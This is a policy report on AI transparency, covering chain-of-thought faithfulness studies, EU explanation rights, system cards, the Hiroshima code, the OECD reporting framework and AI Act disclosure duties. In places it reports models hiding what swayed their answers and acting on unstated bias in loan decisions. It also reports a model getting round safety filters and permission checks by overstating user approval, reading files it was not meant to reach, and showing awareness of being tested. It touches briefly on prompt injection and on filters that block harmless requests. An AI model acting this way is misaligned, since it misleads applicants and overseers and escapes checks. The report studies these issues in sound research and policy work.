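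How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged the supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and the professor's opinion in 53.9%. When the hint was that the model itself had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it in only 35.5%. If models that assess loans behave the same way, their reasoning may be least reliable about ordinary social cues, which applicants are also unlikely to suspect.

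These percentages depend heavily on the test and should not be treated as fixed properties of a model. When the same answers were judged by a second method, the overall rate was 82.6%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young used as a template, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Likely reasons for the difference include more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. In both studies, however, models often left out something that had changed their answer.

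An affected person may see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found that the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the difference may simply reflect the instructions, which told the models to select exactly one option. A short final answer would omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who received only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

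In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to a real lending decision. They had seven models from 2025 approve or reject applications from a set of 2,500 synthetic ones. They used other language models to produce pairs of applications meant to differ in only one attribute, such as the applicant's religion or tone of writing. They counted an attribute as an unstated influence if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

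Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Each applicant would have received a reason that sounded sensible, and only someone who saw both could have spotted the problem. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and they usually didn't cite the tone either.

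The effects were small, and the rewritten applications may sometimes have differed in more than the intended attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues also stress that an unstated influence is not necessarily unfair discrimination. Even so, the results show why a bank should not treat a model's reasoning as a record of its decision. Even reasoning that mentions an attribute may not reveal its effect. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' reasoning did, and in loan decisions it sometimes described them as irrelevant, but they may still have affected the decision.

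*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by planting errors in the reasoning and checking whether they change what follows. Whether it does depends on the difficulty of the task, so reasoning that a model needs for a hard problem may have little effect on its answer to an easy one. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

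Visible reasoning may also become less informative. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models, partly by reading their reasoning, are weakening.

### What interpretability research offers an affected person

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings directly, so they do not have to accept its written reasoning as true. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present VERITAS, a method that translates activity in a model's successive layers into words for each piece of text the model generates as it reasons. They then train a classifier on the resulting traces to detect where the written reasoning departs from the internal process. They report that the method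 works across different datasets and types of model.

This could help a developer or an auditor decide which explanations to distrust, but it would help a refused applicant much less. A warning that the model's reasoning was probably unfaithful would not tell her the real reason she was refused, and she would need an expert to interpret a trace of the model's layers. The translation into words could also be wrong, so someone would have to check it against the model's behaviour. A bank that uses a model only through another company's online service usually can't examine its layers at all.

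For now, she would probably learn more from a simpler test. If she suspects her religion affected the result, the bank can remove it from the application and run the system again, several times if the answers vary. A different result would be good evidence that her religion mattered in her case, but an unchanged result would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because her name or address might still suggest her religion. Interpretability research might eventually help to find such clues, but it does not yet offer a dependable way to turn a language model's internal activity into a reason she could use.

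### The right to an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what that phrase means for a credit assessment.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had.

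A second Austrian court then appointed an expert to work out what CK should receive. The expert thought she should get almost the whole scorecard: her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

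The Court of Justice confirmed that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation", but it defined that right by what she could understand. The company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not easily understand either. The complexity of the process did not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

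The words "actually applied" could be important for language models, although the case did not involve one. If a bank copies a model's written reasoning into a letter without checking it, the reasons may sound convincing but not describe how the decision was made. Such a letter would probably fail the court's test. A counterfactual that the bank had verified by rerunning the system would be much safer.

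The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores the expert requested. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

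The judgment leaves national courts to decide how much detail is enough. *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data* (Brian Nougrères, 2023), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, quotes earlier suggestions from the Spanish data protection agency about what to disclose. These include the age of the data, the relative weight of each item, the system's error rates and whether a qualified person supervises it. An applicant could reasonably want both the weights, which help to explain an individual decision, and the error rates, which indicate how far to trust the system in general.

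This right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might try to avoid it by having an employee sign off on each result. The Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the decision may still fall outside this rule if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence.

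Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses that gap by letting people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions the deployer bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

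Because Article 86 covers decisions in which a person takes part, the bank has to explain how the loan officer used the score and the main reasons for the refusal. Article 86 does not explicitly require the bank to explain how the model produced the score. A bank might therefore say only that the score was low and that the officer relied on it, and claim to have complied. That reading would give the applicant little useful information, and it fits badly with the word "meaningful" in the article. Courts may well draw on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment when they interpret Article 86, but they might not, because that case concerned a different law.

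### Whether explainability costs accuracy

The OECD warns that explainability can reduce accuracy. An EU expert group similarly wrote in its 2019 guidelines, which Brian Nougrères also quotes, that organisations might have to give up some accuracy for explainability, or the reverse. The concern is plausible for a system that reads medical scans, where a diagnosis may depend on subtle patterns across thousands of pixels.

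Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that this trade-off is generally necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of well-structured, meaningful facts. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. On data from Florida, a few readable rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

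Rudin also objects to explaining complex models after the fact. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it in place of the model. If it doesn't, some people will receive false reasons. The loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues strengthen this objection, since the models' stated reasons often omitted an attribute that had changed the decision.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions such as credit scoring, where most of the relevant facts fit in a table. It is weaker for free text and images. But a bank can often separate reading the documents from scoring the applicant, as in the loan example, so that any misreading appears as a figure she can recognise and correct. A bank that lets the language model make the whole decision should be able to show that the gain in accuracy justifies losing this check.

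A bank comparing a complex model with a simple one should count the mistakes that explanations help applicants correct, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Suppose the complex model decides 82 of every 100 applications correctly and the simple one decides 81. If the simple model's clearer explanations help applicants correct two more mistakes in every 100 applications, the bank will make better decisions with the simple model, despite its lower accuracy in tests. These numbers are invented, and a bank would have to measure the real ones.

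The OECD's other concerns, about cost, privacy and security, are harder to dismiss. A good simple model can take considerable time and expertise to build, which may be difficult for a small company. Explaining why two similar applicants had different results could reveal one person's finances to the other. Explanations can also reveal a model's details, especially if the model is simple. For example, an applicant who learns that €600 of debt lowered her score by 150 points can work out the exact weight the model gives to debt. These are reasons to choose the form of an explanation carefully, and in some cases to let a regulator or court see more than the applicant does, but they do not justify giving the applicant no reason at all.

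## Public reports on advanced models

A bank that builds a loan system on another company's language model needs to know what the model does badly. So do the developer's other customers, regulators, researchers and people who use the model as a chatbot. Developers now publish much of this information in one document released with each new model, and the G7 governments have included such documents in their code of conduct.

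The idea of publishing reports on AI models predates today's chatbots. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short standard form, called a model card, with every trained model. The card would state who built the model, what uses they intended or advised against, what data they used, and how the model's accuracy varied between groups of people. One example card was for a model that detects smiles in photographs, and it compared the model's error rates by age and gender.

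A page or two may be enough for a model with a single use, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed list of uses, and some of its risks depend on what a hostile user could get it to do. Developers of these models therefore publish longer documents, usually called system cards, which also cover safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that companies increasingly use such cards to inform users, regulators and outside researchers. Writing one document for all these readers is hard. The OECD's *Building trust in AI*, a post on its policy website, warns that standard model cards can be technically comprehensive and still fail to tell non-specialists the main points.

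### Inside a system card

On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic published a system card for a new Claude model, which it offers under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long.

After a summary, Anthropic describes the model's training in a single page. The data were a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Anthropic says that its web crawler follows site owners' instructions for crawlers and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. On that page, it does not name any dataset or give the model's size or the computing power used.

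The next 31 pages are mostly about catastrophic risks. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The card is evidently more than advertising, since these findings do little to sell the model.

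In the next chapter, on hacking, Anthropic reports that the model has the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it has released. It also reports that it set Fable 5.1's filters cautiously enough to block some harmless requests. This matters to customers such as security firms, whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

Anthropic then covers harmful requests, with tests on child safety, self-harm, political bias and elections. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. A company building its own product on the model would presumably have to write similar instructions itself.

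The bank should probably read the chapter on agents most closely. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. One of their weaknesses is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads, as an applicant could do with a bank statement. Anthropic reports that, on one outside benchmark, Mythos 5.1 resisted such attacks better than any of the company's earlier models. The company also gives separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing.

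The longest chapter, at nearly 50 pages, is about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (responses), the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. The summary does not give the total number of completions, but 0.01% of ten million would be 1,000 cases. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach.

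The remaining chapters cover the model's possible welfare and its abilities. About 40 pages are on abilities, mostly benchmark results in fields such as programming, law and medicine. The contents list has no heading on lending, understandably, since no developer could test every use. The bank would still have to test the model on its own applicants' documents.

Even a careful reader could misunderstand some results. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5.1 and others on Fable 5.1, and noted which version it used. But it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the summary and no safeguards later. A customer of Fable 5.1 should check which version a result belongs to before relying on it.

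Other developers arrange their cards differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, has separate chapters on health and on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. It too covers training in about a page. Its assessment of catastrophic risks begins on page 71, while the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, comes near the front. Readers comparing two companies' models, or even two models from one company, therefore have to search for the matching sections.

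### Who ran the tests, and whether they still work

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself. Outside testers can catch some of what a developer's own tests miss if they get access early enough. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. OpenAI's protections included refusal training and separate filters around the model. With the filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening.

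SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have been exposed to the fault. SecureBio found this weakness in the model only because OpenAI had provided a version without the filters that hid it. SecureBio then published its own account, so readers do not have to rely solely on OpenAI's.

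Outside testing does not help much if the model can tell it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review of OpenAI's card, highlights the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor. If a model behaves better during tests, its card could report the results accurately and still mislead readers about everyday use. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. He still credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI itself disclosed the problem with its tests.

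### What the Hiroshima code asks developers to publish

In Action 3 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 governments ask developers to publish transparency reports, much like system cards, with "meaningful information for all new significant releases" and to keep the reports up to date. Because the governments do not define "significant", each developer decides whether a modest update needs a new report. Anthropic wrote a full card for version 5.1, and OpenAI attached a change log to its GPT-6.2 card.

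The governments give four examples of what a report should contain. Anthropic's card covers all four to some extent.

| Action 3 | Anthropic's card of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Details of evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights | Most of the card, though no heading mentions human rights |
| Abilities, and significant limitations that affect appropriate use | About 40 pages on abilities; limitations spread across several chapters; prohibited uses in a separate policy |
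| Effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy | Tests of political and social bias and of election-related requests; no heading on privacy |
| Results of red-teaming to decide whether the model is ready to leave development | Internal and external attempts to break the safeguards, including by prompt injection |

Training data and computing power are not among the examples in Action 3, so a developer can follow it while saying little about either. The code covers data mainly in Action 11, where transparency is only one of the measures developers "could" take to manage data quality. The code therefore does little to help researchers find out what a model was trained on.

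Under Action 3, reports should also be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A bank's engineers could probably use a 200-page card, but the bank would have to turn the relevant parts into instructions for its loan officers.

Action 4 concerns information that developers share with one another and with governments, civil society and academia, including evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and incidents. Developers should also work with other organisations to report relevant information to the public. The governments add that this reporting should protect intellectual property, a condition they did not attach to Action 3.

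Under Action 5, developers should disclose how they govern themselves, including their policies for assessing and reducing risks, the people or bodies accountable for them and, where appropriate, their privacy policies, including for what users type. Readers need these documents to understand parts of a system card. For example, Anthropic's finding that its model falls below a certain threshold for biological weapons is useful only if readers can look up the threshold and what the company has promised to do once a model crosses it.

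Action 3 has no explicit exception for security. Under Action 6, however, developers should secure their model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against theft and insider threats. The two actions can conflict when developers report red-teaming results, because a full account of a successful attack might help someone repeat it.

A developer that leaves out such details can point to the code's general wording, which calls for action "commensurate to the risks" and qualifies the contents of the reports with "as appropriate". The developer could also give the details to a government under Action 4. But the code contains no test for deciding what is too dangerous to publish and no request that developers mark what they have left out. Readers may be unable to tell whether a developer omitted a result for security or to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic made one omission visible by referring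 readers to a risk report from August 2026 that it had published in redacted form.

### How the HAIP reporting framework works

System cards describe models. The G7 governments also wanted a way to see whether companies were following the code as a whole. At their request, the OECD developed the HAIP reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire named after the Hiroshima AI Process. It opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

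*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the first round, says that an organisation can take part only if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or in another place that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. The organisation does not have to develop large models, and consultants, telephone companies and a school have filed reports.

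The organisation then answers questions on seven themes:

1. how it identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages risks and secures information;
3. what it reports about its systems;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it helps people recognise AI-generated content;
6. what safety research it conducts or funds;
7. how it advances human and global interests.

Together, these cover the code's eleven actions. The third theme corresponds most closely to Action 3, and an organisation that already publishes system cards can refer to them there.

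*Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the remaining steps. The reporting organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are correct. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the organisation on its website. The OECD can also ask for supporting information that it will not publish, and it expects a new report at least every 12 months.

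Under the pilot rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from the list for supplying inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. This is the framework's nearest equivalent to a penalty. Because the OECD does not check the answers itself, it would probably learn of a false answer only from an employee, customer or journalist.

The OECD tells organisations to leave confidential, proprietary, personal or otherwise sensitive information out of their reports, and it does not redact anything before publication. A company that wants to explain a serious unfixed weakness would therefore have to do so elsewhere.

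The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The new version distinguishes model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions that fit its role. In the loan example, the company that trained the language model would answer as a model developer. The bank might answer as an application developer, a deployer or both.

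Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and read how each describes it. The OECD also added questions about agents and simplified the form for small companies.

### Who has filed

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports under version 2.0, many of them for the second time. The OECD published these together on 2 October and added four more in November. By the end of November, its register showed the following for some leading developers.

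| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report under version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version. Fewer than half of them had filed by 30 November. The others may still do so, since the OECD has moved the deadline for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. Anthropic was not on the May list but also filed.

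Chinese organisations make the best open-weight models, but none appears in the register for either year. The framework therefore provides no information about how they manage risks, except where another company reports on using their models.

The total rose from 25 organisations in 2025 to 31 by October, but many of the participants changed. About 16 of the 2025 group filed again, and about 15 organisations were new. Nine of the 31 were French, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so French companies may have filed because they received encouragement that others did not. If so, participation could fall once another country holds the presidency.

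### What the two rounds found

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that, in the first round, companies that sell to the public published model cards, system cards and company reports, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts with their customers.

A contract can serve a bank better than a public report, because the bank may obtain more specific information than a developer would publish, along with a right to sue if that information is false. But people outside the contract, such as a refused applicant or a researcher who wants to compare lenders' systems, cannot read it. Contracts can meet the OECD's aim of informing people who use a system at work, but they contribute little to public understanding.

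The OECD also found that large technology companies had more advanced evaluation methods, and that organisations worked more with academics and governments than with civil society groups. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond trials of technical methods for marking AI-generated content.

Most figures from the second round so far are about agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of those described specific ways to identify agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

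That last number is low, given that much of an agent's risk comes from the systems it is connected to. A model that misreads a document can do more harm if it can send payments than if it only drafts letters. The figure counts only what organisations reported, so it could understate the practice, since some may assess the whole system without mentioning it. It could also overstate it, because nobody checked that the eight had carried out the assessments they described.

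### Reports that are hard to compare or check

Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the first-round reports and received 110 responses to a survey of people working in AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two companies' testing might find that one described a committee and the other a benchmark.

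Many of the original 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something, so organisations could easily answer yes without explaining how. Companies described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can change or delete after filing.

Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of large models gave less detail than they could have and pointed to their own published documents, even though these companies face intense scrutiny and have staff to answer questions. In its ten-page 2025 report, Anthropic answered a question about its risk metrics by directing readers to another document. This is reasonable if that document contains the answer, and a system card may well contain a better one, but it defeats the purpose of a common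 questionnaire, which is to let readers compare answers side by side.

One remedy would be to score or rank the reports. Participants in the first round strongly opposed this, arguing that it could punish honesty and deter companies from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, because if nobody verifies the answers, a company that admits to a weakness would score below one that conceals it. But that is also a reason to check the reports. The companies had another reason to object, since closer comparison could, as Bogen and colleagues note, expose gaps between a company's practices and those of its peers.

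Like the participants, the OECD opposes ranking, and it wants them to learn from each other instead, for example in workshops. Participants in the first round said that preparing a report was useful because it made technical, legal and executive staff agree on who was responsible for what. A company can gain this benefit even if few outsiders read its report. About half of the respondents to the survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

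Version 2.0 partly solves the problem of comparing reports. The tick-boxes made it possible to count the answers about agents, and the separate roles should stop readers from comparing a bank's answers with those of a company that trains models. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured and open questions and tailoring the guidance to each role. They also wanted organisations to disclose which parts of their reports were independently audited, by whom, and what the auditors found. Because the OECD still does not verify the answers, these disclosures would give readers more confidence than another tick-box would.

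Companies can give more useful answers while still excluding sensitive information. For example, a company could report how many attacks its testers tried, what share succeeded and how long repairs took without describing the methods. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measures like these, but warned that too many detailed questions could discourage small companies.

### Overlap with European rules

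Companies operating in the EU may already hold much of the information the questionnaire asks for. In June 2026 the French AI safety organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), the EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of the questions, and 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

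Together, the two percentages mean that 46% of the questions align at least partially with the EU rules. The rest either concern matters outside those rules or cover the same subject but ask for something substantially different. A company could therefore reuse much of its compliance work, but it could not simply copy its EU paperwork into the form.

The overlap weakens the complaint that the framework creates extra work, at least for companies that already follow the EU rules. One thing a HAIP report can still add is publication. A company may prepare evidence for a European regulator that its customers never see, and a report could show some of it to a bank in Canada or Japan. But the company would choose how to present the evidence, and the bank would not have the regulator's power to ask whether it is true.

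## Laws that turn the principles into duties

The international principles let AI actors decide much of what they disclose, and nobody checks the answers in a HAIP report. Laws can specify in advance who must disclose what, to whom and when. The EU has the broadest such law. Several US states have narrower ones for the most powerful models, and China has concentrated on labelling AI-generated content.

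### The EU AI Act and its revised dates

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state. It also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. The Act's term for a developer is "provider", which includes a company that pays someone else to build a system and then offers it under its own name.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July, and its most significant change was postponing the rules for many "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

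| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 53: documents about general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones |
| Article 50: notices and labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50: hidden marks in the output of systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 13: instructions for high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
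| Article 13: instructions for high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, which reflects the amended law. Under the original timetable, Article 13 would have applied to lenders' systems from August 2026. Rules on chatbots and generated images have therefore taken effect well before those on credit decisions, where a mistake usually harms a person more.

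### Instructions for deployers of high-risk systems

Suppose a bank buys a finished loan screening system from another company. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the seller must design the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions containing at least:

- the developer's identity and contact details;
- the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything known or foreseeable that could affect them;
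- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse;
- what the system can do to help explain its output, and how to interpret that output;
- its performance for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs;
- planned changes, measures for human oversight, the computing resources and maintenance it needs, and how to keep and read its logs.

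This would give the bank much of what the OECD only recommends. If the seller knows the system sometimes counts a single hospital bill as a monthly debt, the seller has to mention this in the instructions, because the error affects accuracy.

Article 13 requires some items in the instructions, including performance figures for particular groups, only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A seller could hardly argue that these figures are inappropriate for a credit-scoring system. It may have more difficulty making the instructions both "concise" and "complete", as the article also requires.

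The instructions go to the bank, and a refused applicant has no right under Article 13 to see them. Other parts of the Act protect her more directly. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers will also have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Article 86 adds the right to an explanation of an individual decision.

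Article 13 is less useful to a bank that builds its own system, since the bank would be writing instructions for itself. The bank lacks information about the language model inside the system, which Article 53 covers.

### Notices and labels for people who meet AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Developers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (official text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

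The OECD principle seems to place this duty mainly on the deployer. EU lawmakers gave it to the developer, which can build the notice into a product once, for all its customers.

The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, limits the duty to disclose AI to direct, two-way exchanges between a person and an AI system. Systems that work only in the background are exempt. A bank's chatbot must therefore identify itself as AI, but Article 50 does not require that an applicant who fills in a form be told that AI will score it. Article 26 will require this when it applies in December 2027.

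Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin. The marks must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. Source code and standard editing functions are exempt. People need a suitable tool to detect the marks, so on their own the marks are more useful to platforms and investigators than to the public.

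Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A discreet notice is enough for an obviously artistic or satirical work. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it for more than spelling and someone holds editorial responsibility.

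A person who makes a deepfake for private purposes and posts it on social media is not a deployer under the Act and does not have to label it. The developer's hidden mark may then be the only sign that the video is fake, and it will help only if the platform checks for it.

Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must tell the people exposed to it but, according to the Commission, need not explain its purpose. A shopper might learn that a camera is analysing her expression but not what the shop does with the result, although data protection law may entitle her to know.

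National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, enforces it when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model, or the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Documents about general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what the developer of a general-purpose model must provide. Authorities can ask for technical documentation, including evaluation results. Companies that build on the model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The developer must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, in a format set by the AI Office.

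A bank that builds on another company's language model has a legal claim to information that the OECD Recommendation does not guarantee. The developer can still protect trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about whether a detail is a limitation the developer must disclose or a secret it can withhold.

EU lawmakers and the G7 governments chose almost opposite subjects for public disclosure. Action 3 of the G7's Hiroshima code covers a model's abilities, limitations and test results but not its training data. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the training data, while information about abilities and limitations goes to business customers and authorities. A researcher in Europe may therefore have a legal right to read about a model's training data but see its error rates only if the developer chooses to publish them.

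Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documents for authorities and business customers if the licence is free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, and every developer must still publish the training summary. The exemption removes the developer's duty to describe a model's weaknesses, even though a bank can't identify them from the weights. Part of the reason for it is presumably that anyone can examine an open model directly.

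The limit on fines is the same as for Article 50. Munteanu (2026) explains in *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor* that the limit for developers of general-purpose models is the higher of the two amounts.

### The model documentation form

The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives the most detailed account of who should know what. Independent experts drafted the code, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 21 organisations have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they must prove compliance in some other way.

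The transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a form with boxes that show who each item is for. The table groups the form's main entries. "Builders" are companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, as the bank does.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of developer and model, release dates, any earlier models it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
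| General architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Proof of authenticity, main design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ways to obtain the model | Those on the EU market | Those on the EU market | Those open to builders |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
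| Other available material, such as training data or code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usage policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration, hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Training steps and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and broad sources of data, and how the developer processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and chose the data, and its scope | Yes | Yes | No |
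| Checks for unsuitable sources and for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
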